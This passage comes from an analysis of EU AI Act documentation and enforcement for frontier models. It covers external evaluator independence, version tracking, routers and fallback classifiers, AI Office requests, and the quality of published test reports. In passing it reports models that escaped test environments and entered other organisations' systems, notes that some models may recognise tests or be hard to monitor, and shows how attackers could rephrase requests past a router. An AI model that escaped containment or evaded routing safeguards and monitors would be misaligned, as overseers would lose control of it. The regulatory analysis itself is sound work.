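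The same card illustrates the principle in Appendix 3.3. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5 and gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Some of the company's other reports cover remediation in more detail. For example, a risk report from early 2026 includes a section on the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests, and on whether the company has fixed them.

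Adversarial testing results from different companies are hard to compare. The trade publication VentureBeat set several results for 2025 models side by side and noted that the metrics and attack methods differ. Anthropic reported stopping 96% of attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, or 99.4% with additional safeguards. Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the attacks it tried, and OpenAI published a score of 0.86 for how well two of its models ranked conflicting instructions. An official cannot conclude from such numbers that one provider's safeguards are stronger than another's, though one company's results over time can be informative if the tests stay the same.

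### Independent external evaluators

Under Annex XI, a provider may describe only internal testing if it did no other kind. Appendix 3.5 of the Code is stricter, requiring signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Code does not require these evaluators to do red teaming, so a signatory could hire an outside firm to measure the model's capabilities and have its own employees test the safeguards. If the fictional provider did this, nobody outside the company would check the evidence its release depends on.

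To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They also need suitable information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs without their express permission, because a company watching the attacks might block them before the evaluators finished.

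A signatory may go without external evaluators for a risk in only two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second is when the signatory fails to appoint anyone qualified despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

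The second exception makes the timetable tight. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so for a release on 1 March 2027 the provider would have to open the call by 4 January. Even that date leaves no time to choose an evaluator, sign a contract or fix problems. A provider that opened its call in February would find it hard to argue that it had searched early.

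Measure 7.4 requires a signatory with no external evaluator to justify in the Model Report how it met one of the two exceptions. If the signatory searched for an evaluator and found none suitable, the useful evidence is the date of the call, the number of applicants and the reason for rejecting each one. If the signatory did use an evaluator, it must explain its choice using the qualification criteria and include any available report, subject to confidentiality.

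The wording of that measure leaves a gap, because the duty to use evaluators applies to each risk separately, while the duty to justify their absence applies if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A signatory with an outside tester for cyberattacks but none for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control could claim that it owes no justification. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a provider can avoid the dispute by listing, for each risk, the evaluator or the exception it relies on.

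### How the AI Office judges independence

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or in its management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. But the signatory usually pays the evaluator, and the definition does not specify how much payment makes an evaluator financially dependent.

The AI Office is developing a scoring system for this. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion that October. According to the European Commission's summary, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, be skilled in evaluating models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants welcomed the proposal but asked the AI Office to clarify the scoring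 and the criteria for financial and management independence. The report sets out the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

Once complete, the system could give providers a firmer basis for explaining their choice under Measure 7.4. Its scope is limited, however, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for independent experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. An evaluator whom a provider can use may therefore not qualify to work for the Commission.

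The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for them to come from organisations that the AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies and that accept no payment contingent on findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.

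These conditions leave out some of the pressures on an evaluator. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the employment check in a longer standard from the same forum misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the prospect of future access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

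The Code only partly protects evaluators from pressure by the company whose model they test. Measure 3.5 forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who test a model after release, and generally limits how long a company can delay publication of their findings to 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 contains no such protection for evaluators who work before release, and neither provision obliges a company to rehire a critical evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest on tests that companies run or on vendors they select, and proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding.

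The AI Office is considering further safeguards for evaluators who have employee-like access for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, for a workshop in January 2027, mentions cooling-off periods, rotating individual evaluators, and the question of whether a regulator should grade evaluators.

Until the AI Office settles its criteria, a provider can record facts that let an official judge independence under any of these approaches. These include the share of the evaluator's revenue that comes from the provider, other contracts between them, the terms of payment, and any recent or expected employment of the evaluator's staff by the provider. The provider should also record who could edit the evaluator's report, and whether the provider dropped an evaluator it had used for an earlier model. In the fictional entry, having a former employee among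 the four testers does not necessarily disqualify the firm, but an official can consider that fact only because the provider recorded it.

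## Documenting changes to the model and the system around it

The fixes at the end of the fictional red-teaming campaign produced a new version of the model, candidate 4, only days before release. Most of the provider's test results therefore come from other versions. To rely on a result, an official needs to know which version the team tested and what software surrounded it. The provider has to explain this under the second half of item 2, on "model adaptations", and item 3, on "system architecture".

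### What "model adaptations" refers to

In item 2, *Annex XI* covers the measures for "conducting" adversarial testing, followed by "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Only a comma separates the two phrases, so it is unclear whether adaptations are a separate subject or part of the testing.

If adaptations are a separate subject from testing, the provider must describe in detail everything it did to the model after training the base model, which only predicts text. That includes training the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and write better code. If adaptations are part of the testing, the provider could describe only those connected with its tests. In the fictional example, these would be the version without refusal training, which the team made to measure capabilities, and the later training against attack methods A and B. The provider could leave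 out extra training in programming, even if it made the model better at hacking.

The wording of item 2 favours treating model adaptations as a separate subject from adversarial testing, because alignment is not a kind of testing. The best argument against this reading is that Section 1 already requires every provider to document its training methods and main design choices. However, Section 1 requires only "relevant information" on the development process, while item 2 requires a detailed description. A court would probably also check how the Act's other official language versions link the two halves of the sentence, since all versions carry equal legal weight.

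### A record of versions

Under the glossary in the European Commission's Code, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A provider can track them in a table like this one for the fictional model.

| Version | Change | Purpose | Test results from this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 30 October 2026 | None | Starting point | Light tests during training |
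| Version T, 11 January 2027 | Base model trained to follow instructions, write code and use tools | Measuring capabilities without refusals | Cyber test: 38, then 52 of 100 tasks solved |
| Candidate 3, 22 January 2027 | Version T with refusal training | Planned release | Red teaming: 21 of 1,400 attempts succeeded |
| Candidate 4, 23 February 2027 | Candidate 3 with refusal training against methods A and B | Fixing weaknesses | Retest: none of 60 attempts succeeded |

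Nobody ran the cyber test on candidate 4. That is defensible if the model has had only refusal training since version T, because such training is unlikely to teach it new hacking skills. If the team had also given candidate 4 two weeks of programming training, the score of 52 could understate its hacking ability. An official would notice this only if the provider listed the programming training, which a record limited to adaptations made for the tests would omit.

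Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models released in June, reports results from the final versions unless it states otherwise. But the biological and chemical red teaming, the uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons used an earlier version without harmlessness training. According to a footnote, the company did not directly compare this version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Running a few of the automated tests on both versions would have provided some evidence for that expectation with much less work than repeating the trials.

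### Wording borrowed from the rules for AI systems

Item 3 closely matches a requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Point 2(c) of Annex IV requires a description of how software components "build on or feed into each other". Annex XI omits "on", which looks like a copying error, and the Code repeats the omission.

The requirement suits a finished system, which has an intended purpose, a user interface and hardware to run on. A model is usually just one component of such a system. Its internal layers are not obviously "software components", and Section 1 already covers the model's architecture. That leaves the software around the model for the requirement to cover, and this software may belong to the provider, its customers or both.

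Annex IV also requires providers to list the versions of relevant software and to describe any pre-trained parts from third parties and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Annex XI does not require this for the software around a model. If a provider replaces a filter after release, any requirement to document the change therefore comes from the general duty in Article 53 to keep the documentation up to date.

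Measure 10.1 of the Code deals with the awkward fit by treating the model's architecture and its known integrations into AI systems separately. According to a recital, the safety chapter applies to models, not systems. Signatories nevertheless recognise that their risk assessments should consider the system architecture, other software and available computing power, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. One reason is that these factors can determine whether the safeguards work.

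### Components that change a test result

Five kinds of component matter most for reading an evaluation.

| Component | What it does | How it can change a result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model run code, search the web or operate a computer | A model may fail tasks without them that it could otherwise solve |
| Scaffolding | Runs the model in a loop, passes it the output of its tools and decides when to stop | It can end an attempt too early or prompt the model to try again |
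| Filters | Block harmful inputs or outputs | They lower scores on harmful tasks and sometimes on harmless ones |
| Monitors | Look for suspicious patterns, often across many requests | They may barely affect a short test but stop a persistent attacker |
| Routers | Choose which model answers a request | The score may combine the work of several models |

Scaffolding can affect results even when nobody intends it to. Anthropic changed the scaffolding it uses for Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, because the old one caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at one setting. In ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test with 16 stages, Anthropic compared uninterrupted attempts with attempts in which the software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The prompting made little difference, raising the average from 10.44 to 10.75 stages.

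The system prompt also belongs in the documentation. Before the June release, Anthropic found that the new model responded worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed this largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. API customers who write their own system prompt would not automatically get that improvement, so a test on claude.ai would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in their products.

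### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

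The effect on test results depends heavily on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported these scores:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |
| Fable 5, with 20.9% of attempts switching to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |

If the classifiers had diverted attempts at random, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%, the weighted average of the other two scores. Its lower actual score suggests the diverted attempts went unusually badly. Assuming the other attempts did as well as Mythos 5 on average, the diverted ones scored only about 70%. The classifiers may have diverted harder tasks, or the change of model partway through may have disrupted the work. With only 89 tasks, some of the gap could also be chance.

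For cybersecurity, the system card gives capability scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off but none for Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because the classifiers consistently flagged such tests. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. By then, the stronger model could have made progress that carried over to Opus 4.8, so a test of the whole system would have been better evidence.

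The launch announcement did include a chart of cyber tests on which Fable 5 made no progress. For that chart, the company blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Both claims can be true, but only of different configurations, and customers encounter both configurations. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests switch to Opus 4.8 automatically and the user receives a notice. Through the API, the system blocks them by default, and developers must turn on the fallback themselves.

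Outside testers ran into the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback answers and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Some logs recorded the change of model separately from the answer, so testers had to search for it.

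The system also changed several times after launch:

- **By 11 June 2026**, Anthropic had replaced a safeguard against the use of Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. The original version weakened the model's answers through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" without telling users, according to *Behold Mythos!*, also in The Batch. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.
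- **On 1 July**, Fable 5 returned after US export controls had led the company to suspend access. A new classifier blocked a reported way around the cyber safeguards in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that it would also flag more harmless coding requests.
- **On 7 August**, a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, as reported in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model.

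The Terminal-Bench score predates the new cyber classifier, so the share of diverted attempts may have changed since. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which pass some requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A provider with this kind of arrangement needs to document what happens to a request that triggers both sets of safeguards.

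The withdrawn safeguard would have been the hardest component for a tester to detect. Someone testing the model's skill at AI research could have measured deliberately weakened answers without realizing. The safeguard is also hard to place in Section 2, because fine-tuning that the system applies only to certain requests is both an adaptation and part of the architecture. A provider should describe such a safeguard under one item and refer to it under the other.

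### What a router does to a score

Suppose a strong model solves 60% of a set of harmful tasks and a weaker model solves 10%. A router sends 90% of these requests to the weaker model. If each task is a single request and the router's mistakes are random, the whole system solves

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

The provider now has several truthful figures to choose from.

| Configuration | Harmful tasks solved |
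|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 60% |
| Whole system, with the weaker model answering diverted requests | 15% |
| Weaker model alone | 10% |
| Whole system, with diverted requests blocked | 6% |

If the documentation gives a figure of 15% without describing the router, an official cannot tell whether it belongs to this system or to a single model that solves 15% unaided. Weight theft is a much greater risk for this system, because a thief who stole the strong model's weights would have a model that solves 60%. If attackers learned to phrase requests so that the router diverted only half of them, the system would solve 35%. Even if the router kept diverting 90%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of reaching the strong model at least once, if each routing decision is independent.

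The 15% figure is uncertain because routers do not make mistakes at random. If the strong model can solve every task that the weaker one can, the system could solve anywhere from 10% to 20% of tasks, depending on which ones the router misses. The provider should test the whole system instead of calculating its score, and report the result alongside both models' scores and the share of requests diverted. It should also record the date of the router's settings, since a new classifier can change the result even if neither model changes.

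### Integrations the provider cannot see

A provider can document its own products fully, but it often does not know how customers use its model. Customers may connect the model to other tools, remove the fallback or add their own router. Anthropic acknowledges that it is much less able to monitor use at other organisations than within the company, and that its limited view of government use makes it harder to test the model in realistic conditions before release.

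The Code allows for this by requiring signatories to describe integrations only as far as they know about them. However, Measure 7.3 also requires them to explain in the Model Report their uncertainties and assumptions about how others will integrate the model. An official can compare those assumptions with the configurations the provider tested. If the provider expects customers to give the model access to a company's internal network but tested it without any tools, the score probably understates what the model can do in those customers' products.

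Under Measure 7.6, a material change in integrations may be a reason to update the Model Report, but a provider can respond only to changes it learns about. The provider could ask its largest customers which tools and safeguards they use, and record their answers with the date. For its other customers, it can document the options and default settings it offers, which at least lets an official see what a customer could have built.

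## How the AI Office obtains and checks the documentation

A provider can keep its Section 2 documentation for years without anyone at the AI Office reading it, because the Act obliges the provider to hand it over only on request. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to back a request with fines. An inquiry that escalated all the way would go through these steps:

| Step | What triggers it | What it can lead to |
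|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Any question about how a provider complies | Voluntary answers and changes in practice |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for documents or information to assess compliance | A duty to answer by a deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a need to investigate a systemic risk | Tests by the AI Office or experts it appoints |
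| Measures (Article 93) | A breach of the documentation duty, or serious concern about a systemic risk | Better documentation or safeguards, or withdrawal of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a misleading answer or a refusal of access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### From conversation to formal request

The office has held compliance dialogues with providers since 2025 and regards them as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not settle. This order is the office's own policy, since Article 91 allows a structured dialogue before a request but does not require one.

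In a dialogue with the provider, an official can ask an engineer why a model's score rose between two versions and may get an answer the same day. But the provider has no deadline and can decline to answer. It also risks less by answering vaguely, because the fines for incomplete information apply most clearly to answers to a formal request.

A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. It can cover all the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, including Section 2 of Annex XI, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission can make a request without suspecting a breach.

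Suppose the AI Office requests the documentation of the fictional model, and the provider leaves out the second run of the cyber test, in which the model solved 52 tasks and failed the risk criterion. The reply is incomplete, and the Commission can fine the provider if the omission was intentional or negligent. Article 91 allows lawyers to reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the reply.

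Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for breaching the Act itself. The maximum is €15 million or, for providers with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The paper also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failing to comply with a request, but Article 101 has no such tier. Those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies.

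Actual fines could be far lower. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and give the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who handles requests and who checks the answers for accuracy. This would also help a provider show that an error was not negligent.

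### Testing the model itself

An incomplete answer, such as a vague description of weak tests, can also lead the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, which may matter more to a provider than a fine. Article 92 allows the office to do this if the information it obtained through requests is insufficient to assess compliance.

The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises it. It needs this power because documentation can be complete and reassuring but wrong. It must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

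Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a model through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". The kind of access determines which claims it can check. Through the API that customers use, testers could attack the released version of the fictional model, candidate 4, and see whether the fixes hold. They could not repeat the cyber test, because the team ran it on version T, which has no refusal training and is not available to customers. To check the test's score of 52, the Commission would need version T, and the provider would need to have kept it. Article 92 does not mention earlier versions or versions without safeguards, although access by other technical means is probably broad enough to include them.

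### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Missing or outdated Section 2 documentation is enough to justify a compliance request. The Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Even if a provider's documentation plainly showed that a model was dangerous, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before requesting mitigation on that ground.

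The Article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". But the Commission would probably evaluate the model first, because it would struggle to defend such a drastic step in court without evidence.

A provider can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way. He warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office does not want a confrontation.

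### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Most of them probably had to answer only about copyright. Euractiv reports that the copyright questions alone went to over 30 developers, which had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries.

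The safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were. She said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, so a provider that received no request may simply have been more forthcoming. The questions covered:

- how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI
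- how much access they give external evaluators
- how they take safety recommendations from outsiders into account
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their obligations under Article 55.

The questions about external evaluators relate directly to Section 2. An official could compare a provider's answers with its documentation of the testers' access and the fixes that followed.

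Mätzler reports that the office called each letter a "simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company can ignore without being fined, although it can be punished for a misleading answer. The Commission must issue a formal decision to compel an answer. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for the AI Act, in which a provider can be fined for not responding only after a second request. Article 91 itself makes no such distinction, so a provider would be unwise to assume it will get a second request before a fine.

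The Commission has not published the requests, their deadlines or the replies, and it is unclear whether it demanded the Section 2 documentation. Virkkunen did not list that documentation among the subjects of the requests. The extra questions on Article 55 do not show whether the Commission asked for it, because the duty to keep it comes from Article 53. Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation by now, but this does not mean that the office asked to see it.

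### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests that summer and entered other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

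In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, points out that she did not name the two companies. Her list also matches the August subjects, so the speech reveals little about what the office asked those companies in particular.

More detail came out in November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to a report from the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changes to risk assessment concerns the quality of the original evaluations, because a company that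 has rewritten its tests will have to explain what was wrong with the old ones.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

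### Models that are not yet on the market

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. If the exclusion covers the incidents, the Commission cannot punish the companies for how they ran the tests, even if they were careless.

The Commission has several arguments that the Act applies before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. Bloomberg's sources suggested, similarly, that the incidents could count as a failure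 of risk assessment during internal research.

Another possible but weaker reply is that an agent breaking into another company's servers counts as "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape from a test environment does not fit that description.

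The dates also matter because the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. The Act covers further testing of a released model, as well as testing of a model that the company already uses internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

The Commission has the stronger argument if a company later releases the model it was testing. If the company never releases the model, the Commission's argument is much weaker, and there would probably be no Section 2 documentation to request. A company that releases a model cannot use the exclusion to leave earlier tests out of the documentation, because Article 53 requires an account of the testing process, most of which takes place before release.

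### Who can read the documentation

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests in particular. Authorities must request only the information they strictly need and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission says each member of the scientific panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

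The public normally sees only what a company chooses to publish, such as a system card, and any summaries the Code of Practice requires. Signatories promise to publish a summary of their Framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code does not require a public version of the Section 2 documentation.

Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including documents from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU courts have accepted a general presumption against releasing the files of many competition investigations, and the Commission would probably claim the same for AI Act files.

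No request for a provider's Section 2 documentation appears to be public yet. Because the Commission must release the parts of a document that no exception covers, an applicant would have a better chance of obtaining specific facts, such as the number of tasks in a test or the dates of the runs, than the whole document.

Outside researchers cannot compare the documentation with a company's public claims, so the AI Office has to do it. It can check whether a score in the system card matches the one in the documentation, and whether an external evaluator and the provider give the same account of the evaluator's access. These checks take little time and need no access to the model.

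### The case that the office is strong enough

The office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Only a few companies develop systemic-risk models, and the Act makes them pay for testing and documentation. The office's task is to find weak points in that work, which takes far fewer people than doing it.

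The AI Office also has outside help. The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The duties of the office's lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, include supporting model testing and evaluation, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office has also invited bids from contractors for technical help, including evaluations of AI agents.

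The same announcement introduced a secure channel for whistleblowers. This could be the office's best protection against selective documentation, because someone on the fictional provider's test team would know about the missing second run even though the provider's answer gives no sign of it.

The AI Office sent formal requests three weeks after gaining its powers and could open investigations within five months. Christoph describes a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months under that law but issued no fines in the first year.

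### The case that it is not

The safety unit is small compared with the companies it supervises. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of staff. Christoph also noted in May that the Digital Omnibus would give the office more work, such as supervising AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

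The AI Office struggles to hire because it pays much less than the industry. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's job postings, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. The experts on the scientific panel do not fill the staffing gap, because most have jobs elsewhere, chiefly in universities.

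Critics also doubt that more documents would solve the problem. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, supported by Stuart Russell and other researchers. The groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. Her objection is too broad for signatories, who must keep track of key decisions under Measure 10.1, but she is right that companies' choices are hard to compare.

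The unit's 40 people could retest roughly 17 models a year if they did nothing else. Repeating the fictional cyber test would take about as much work as the original, which took five people 25 business days, or 125 person-days. Tests of the same size for all four of the Code's specified risks would take 500 person-days per model, and 40 people working 220 days a year have 8,800. Since the unit also has to read reports, send requests and follow up on incidents, it can retest only a few selected results.

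Selective checks could still deter false reporting, because a fine could harm a provider far more than honestly reporting a bad result. They are less useful against a provider that honestly reports weak tests. The AI Office then has to show that the tests fall short of the state of the art, and it needs experts who know the field as well as the provider does.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluations could relieve some of this shortage. Evaluators would work inside a company for months with access similar to an employee's, so they could read the logs, see which runs the company discarded and learn when it chose its risk criteria. Document requests and retests don't reliably reveal these things. The AI Office's January 2027 workshop will cover such evaluations. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

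The legal basis for such teams is doubtful. Articles 91 and 92 cover documents, information and access to the model, but neither mentions entering a company's premises or staying there. Without new legislation, the office would probably need the company's consent, perhaps as a binding commitment under Article 93. Without a binding commitment, the company could end the arrangement as soon as the evaluators found something it wanted to hide.

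## What the documentation reveals about the quality of an assessment

Suppose the AI Office has obtained both the Section 2 documentation and the Model Report for the fictional model. An official knows which tests the provider ran and what scores it reported, but has to answer six more questions to judge the quality of the assessment.

| Question | Section 2 of Annex XI alone | Model Report that follows the Code | Fresh testing |
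|---|---|---|---|
| Did the provider test the right risks? | Partly. The provider describes its tests but need not list the risks it dismissed. | Mostly. It must describe how it identified the risks and justify the result. | Can uncover a risk that nobody looked for. |
| Did it push the model hard enough? | Only if it treats elicitation as part of its strategy or limitations. | Mostly. It must describe the elicitation and the testers' access and resources. | Shows whether more effort raises the score. |
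| Had test material leaked into the training data? | Perhaps, from the stated limitations and the account of the data in Section 1. | Perhaps. The Code gives leak prevention as evidence of a sound result but does not list it among the report's contents. | Yes, in most cases, by comparing scores on old and newly written questions. |
| Did the provider leave out unfavourable runs? | No. The Annex requires results but does not specify all of them. | No. The provider must report all relevant results, but an official cannot see a missing one. | No. A different score does not prove that an earlier run took place. |
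| Was the test environment as described? | No. | Rarely, if a sample transcript happens to contradict the description. | Yes, if testers can inspect the original environment. |
| Did the model know it was being tested? | No. | Sometimes, if the samples include the model's reasoning. | Only partly, because the model may recognise the new test too. |

The Code adds most on the choice of risks and on elicitation, because a provider has to explain both in the Model Report. Even if the explanation is unconvincing, an official can challenge it.

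Unreported runs are a harder problem, and the AI Office would not solve it by running its own tests. If the office repeated the fictional cyber test with two hours per task, it would probably get a score near 52, above the reported 38. The provider could reply that it had never tried two hours. Only the provider's logs or someone who worked on the test could show otherwise. Test software that numbers every run automatically would help, since an official could ask about any missing number.

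### How well companies describe their tests in public

Outsiders cannot read the Section 2 documentation, so the nearest available evidence is what companies publish. The most relevant study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), applied STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to the public reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the description separately and the whole team settled disagreements. The companies could comment before the scores became final. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM.

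Each company described some tests much better than others. In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria were not met by any company for any test. They include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what result would prove the conclusion wrong.

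One of the tests shows how an accurate description can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It disclosed that the models had to choose a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, so they no longer distinguished the two models. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation made after its report, but an official reading OpenAI's report would have had no reason to suspect that o3 had improved.

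The Gemini report did not compare the model with human experts. When Reed and colleagues did, the model beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, because they took the harder version of the test. Even so, an official who could compare the new model only with earlier Gemini models would have learned that it was better than they were, but not whether it was good enough to worry about.

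Broader indices also grade companies, though each measures something different.

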